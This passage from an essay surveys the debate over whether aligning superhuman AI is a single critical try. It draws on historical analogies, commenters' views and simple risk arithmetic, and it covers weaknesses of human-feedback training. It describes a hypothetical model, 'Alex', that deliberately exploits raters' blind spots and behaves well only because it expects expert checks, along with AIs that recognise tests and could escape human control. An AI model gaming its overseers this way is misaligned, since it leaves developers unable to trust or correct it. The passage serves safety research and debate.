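Harms seems right about how to count tries. If the goal is to align the first AI that could permanently defeat humanity, earlier systems are practice for it, however many there are. Collier's more modest claim could still be true, because good practice can make a single attempt very likely to succeed. To reject it, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that the practice won't be good enough. A commenter made a similar complaint about *The Problem*, a MIRI essay. The commenter thought that even if people would probably fail after two years with roughly human-level AI,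 an argument that leaves out those two years is missing important steps.

### Two lost spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He says he has never claimed that people can learn nothing from earlier systems. Most of the essay gives examples of people who had learned a lot and still lost everything.

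NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had planned for such problems by letting it accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. For years, radio updates had let engineers correct mistakes and try again, but they couldn't use an update to fix a mistake that stopped the lander from receiving updates.

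The Mars Observer failed in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked and collected in its pipes during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics extremely well and had flown earlier probes. It could test parts of the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but it could not reproduce the exact conditions of the eleven-month flight.

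France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, after studying the First World War. Its generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and France fell. Yudkowsky stresses that the invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another. But France couldn't watch the first battalion arrive, work out what was wrong with its defences and rebuild them before the next.

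Yudkowsky argues that an effort can survive many small failures and still be a single attempt. His examples are a war, in which France could survive many lost skirmishes, and a shoe company, which can redesign its shoes many times before it runs out of money. He applies the same reasoning to a plan in which several superintelligences keep one another in check, because nobody gets to try another plan if the whole plan fails. His argument therefore covers groups of AIs, including the kinds Carlsmith describes, and doesn't require the failure to involve a single system or happen on a single day.

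He also thinks the step from safe experiments to dangerous AI is much larger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space. Any experiment people survive must involve AI that can't kill them, and an AI that reasons correctly will know it can't. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

### Whether people learn enough

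In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka listed several passages that he thought misrepresented Yudkowsky's point, including Christiano's complaint from 2022. Another commenter explained why with an analogy. If Alice asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question, because she wants to know how much. Similarly, Yudkowsky was asking whether people would learn enough about alignment, but Christiano had accused him of saying they couldn't learn anything.

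Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, saw no contradiction in believing that trial and error is incredibly valuable and that people will get too little of it, and he was sure that Yudkowsky believed both. But he rejected Yudkowsky's suggestion that critics were wilfully misunderstanding him, because most of the people Habryka quoted obviously understood that there would be a critical try. A commenter called Ryan said the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn will carry over, and he didn't think the essay gave any way to work that out.

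Sam Marks, another of the people Habryka had quoted, described the problem as a series of rounds, one for each level of AI ability. In each round, AI has some chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. People can change that chance substantially by using the previous, weaker systems to study alignment, strengthen the world's defences and do useful research. The rounds end when a catastrophe happens or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest safely. Marks thinks Yudkowsky tends to discuss ways this preparation could fail without dealing with the best reasons for expecting it to help.

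A commenter called Steve, who mostly sided with Yudkowsky, pointed out that Germany's plan in 1940 was also a single attempt, and it worked. We therefore can't infer much about the odds from having only one try, because they depend on how hard the task is and how closely the tests resemble the real thing. He also argued that small steps don't always help. If a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful doesn't make the large one any safer. The smaller explosions would be useful if physicists had a theory of how the danger grew with the size of the bomb, which is close to Kosoy's point about experiments.

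Matthew, another commenter, asked whether "one-shot" means anything more than "irreversible", since nobody recovers from any kind of extinction. Someone replied that an asteroid usually sets a deadline. People get two tries if there is time to launch a mission, see it fail and launch another, but only one if they rely on a shield that can't be tested until the asteroid arrives. AI could resemble either case. Gradual progress gives developers more tries as long as they can switch off a system that fails, but no more once a system can stop them from doing so.

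### Several critical tries

Kokotajlo, also commenting on *Irretrievability*, defined "critical" and "first" separately. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything people have tried before. For example, launching a crew in a spacecraft identical to ten that have already returned safely is critical but hardly first.

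He expects several tries that are both. Each generation of AI will help to build the next, and an early generation may find it much easier to make its successor cleverer than to align it. He would give people about a two in three chance of success if they faced only one such try and were no more overoptimistic than usual. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of succeeding at both falls to 44 per cent. Gradual progress could therefore lower people's chances by giving them more tries, because they would have to succeed at all of them.

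But gradual progress could also let developers change the kind of tries they face. Realistic tests would make a later try less of a first try, if developers could stop the AI from recognising them as tests. Monitoring, backup defences and payments to AIs for good behaviour would make a later try less critical, because people might survive a failure.

Kokotajlo doubts that companies will take the time. In several war games run by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, AIs somewhat more capable than people warned their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The players acting as chief executives told them to go ahead anyway, for fear of falling behind. Role-playing exercises like these are only weak evidence of what real executives would do. He puts the chance of companies losing control at 80 or 90 per cent if they race through an intelligence explosion.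 His overall estimate of doom is lower, because governments might agree on good rules first.

Two other commenters had a similar disagreement about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. One hoped it would catch critical failures early enough to make them ordinary ones. The other replied that the company would continue even after detecting a failure, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up.

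### Who accepts which claim

None of the main participants denies that some failures would be irreversible. They differ on the other three claims:

| | Does the danger come at one moment? | Do earlier lessons carry over? | Will institutions act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | It needn't; a long project can still be a single try | Some do, but far too few | Not under the present heads of AI companies |
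| Christiano | A single failure is unlikely to be enough | Many do | Doubtful |
| Collier | Probably not | Perhaps enough of them | Says little about this |
| Harms | It needn't | Some do, but probably too few | Developers already see warnings and carry on |
| Marks | No, the risk returns at each level of ability | Enough to change the odds substantially | Depends on what developers make a priority |
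| Kokotajlo | No, there will probably be several critical tries | Partly | Probably not while companies are racing |

So the single moment, which people usually associate with Yudkowsky, does very little work in the argument. Much more depends on the last two columns, and these affect each other. Suppose AI passes through four levels of ability, and each carries a 30 per cent risk of irreversible failure if people have learned nothing useful from the level before:

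| What people learn and use | Risk at each level | Chance of surviving all four |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 24% |
| Lessons that halve the risk, always applied | 15% | 52% |
| Lessons that remove nine-tenths of it, always applied | 3% | 89% |
| The same excellent lessons, applied at only two levels | 3% or 30% | 46% |

In this example, people do slightly better when developers always use mediocre research than when developers use excellent research half the time. This is a good reason to take Christiano's worry about institutions as seriously as Yudkowsky's worry about science.

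### Human feedback as a test case

Training with human feedback, the method in Cotra's story, is a useful test of whether lessons carry over from current systems to more capable ones, because it clearly works on today's chatbots. It helped turn erratic models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

Wentworth nevertheless calls it uniquely terrible as a plan for alignment, because he thinks it works like the executive's dashboard. It removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. Suppose a weak model has 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and raters can recognise 95 of them. Training removes those and leaves five. A stronger model does more complicated work, so the raters can recognise only 20 of its 100 faults, and training leaves 80. In both cases the raters see no faults by the end, so a developer could easily conclude that the method had worked equally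 well.

Cotra's Alex exploits this gap deliberately, but Wentworth points out that the gap can arise without a clever or deceptive model. Researchers can therefore study it now by asking people who know little about a subject to rate a model's work, training the model on their ratings, and then having experts count the remaining faults. They can also give the raters an AI assistant and see whether the raters catch more faults. A technique that kept closing the gap as models improved would be worth keeping, even if simple human ratings had stopped working.

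Christiano has reason to expect such techniques to exist, since he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He is most hopeful about training in which the judge becomes more intelligent along with the AI. Wentworth's example of a medieval lord suggests that checking isn't always easier. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but the lord would have needed to know a lot of chemistry to check a claim about gunpowder.

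The experiment also works only while some expert knows more about the subject than the model does. And it would miss a model that, like Alex, behaves well because it expects an expert to look at its work later.
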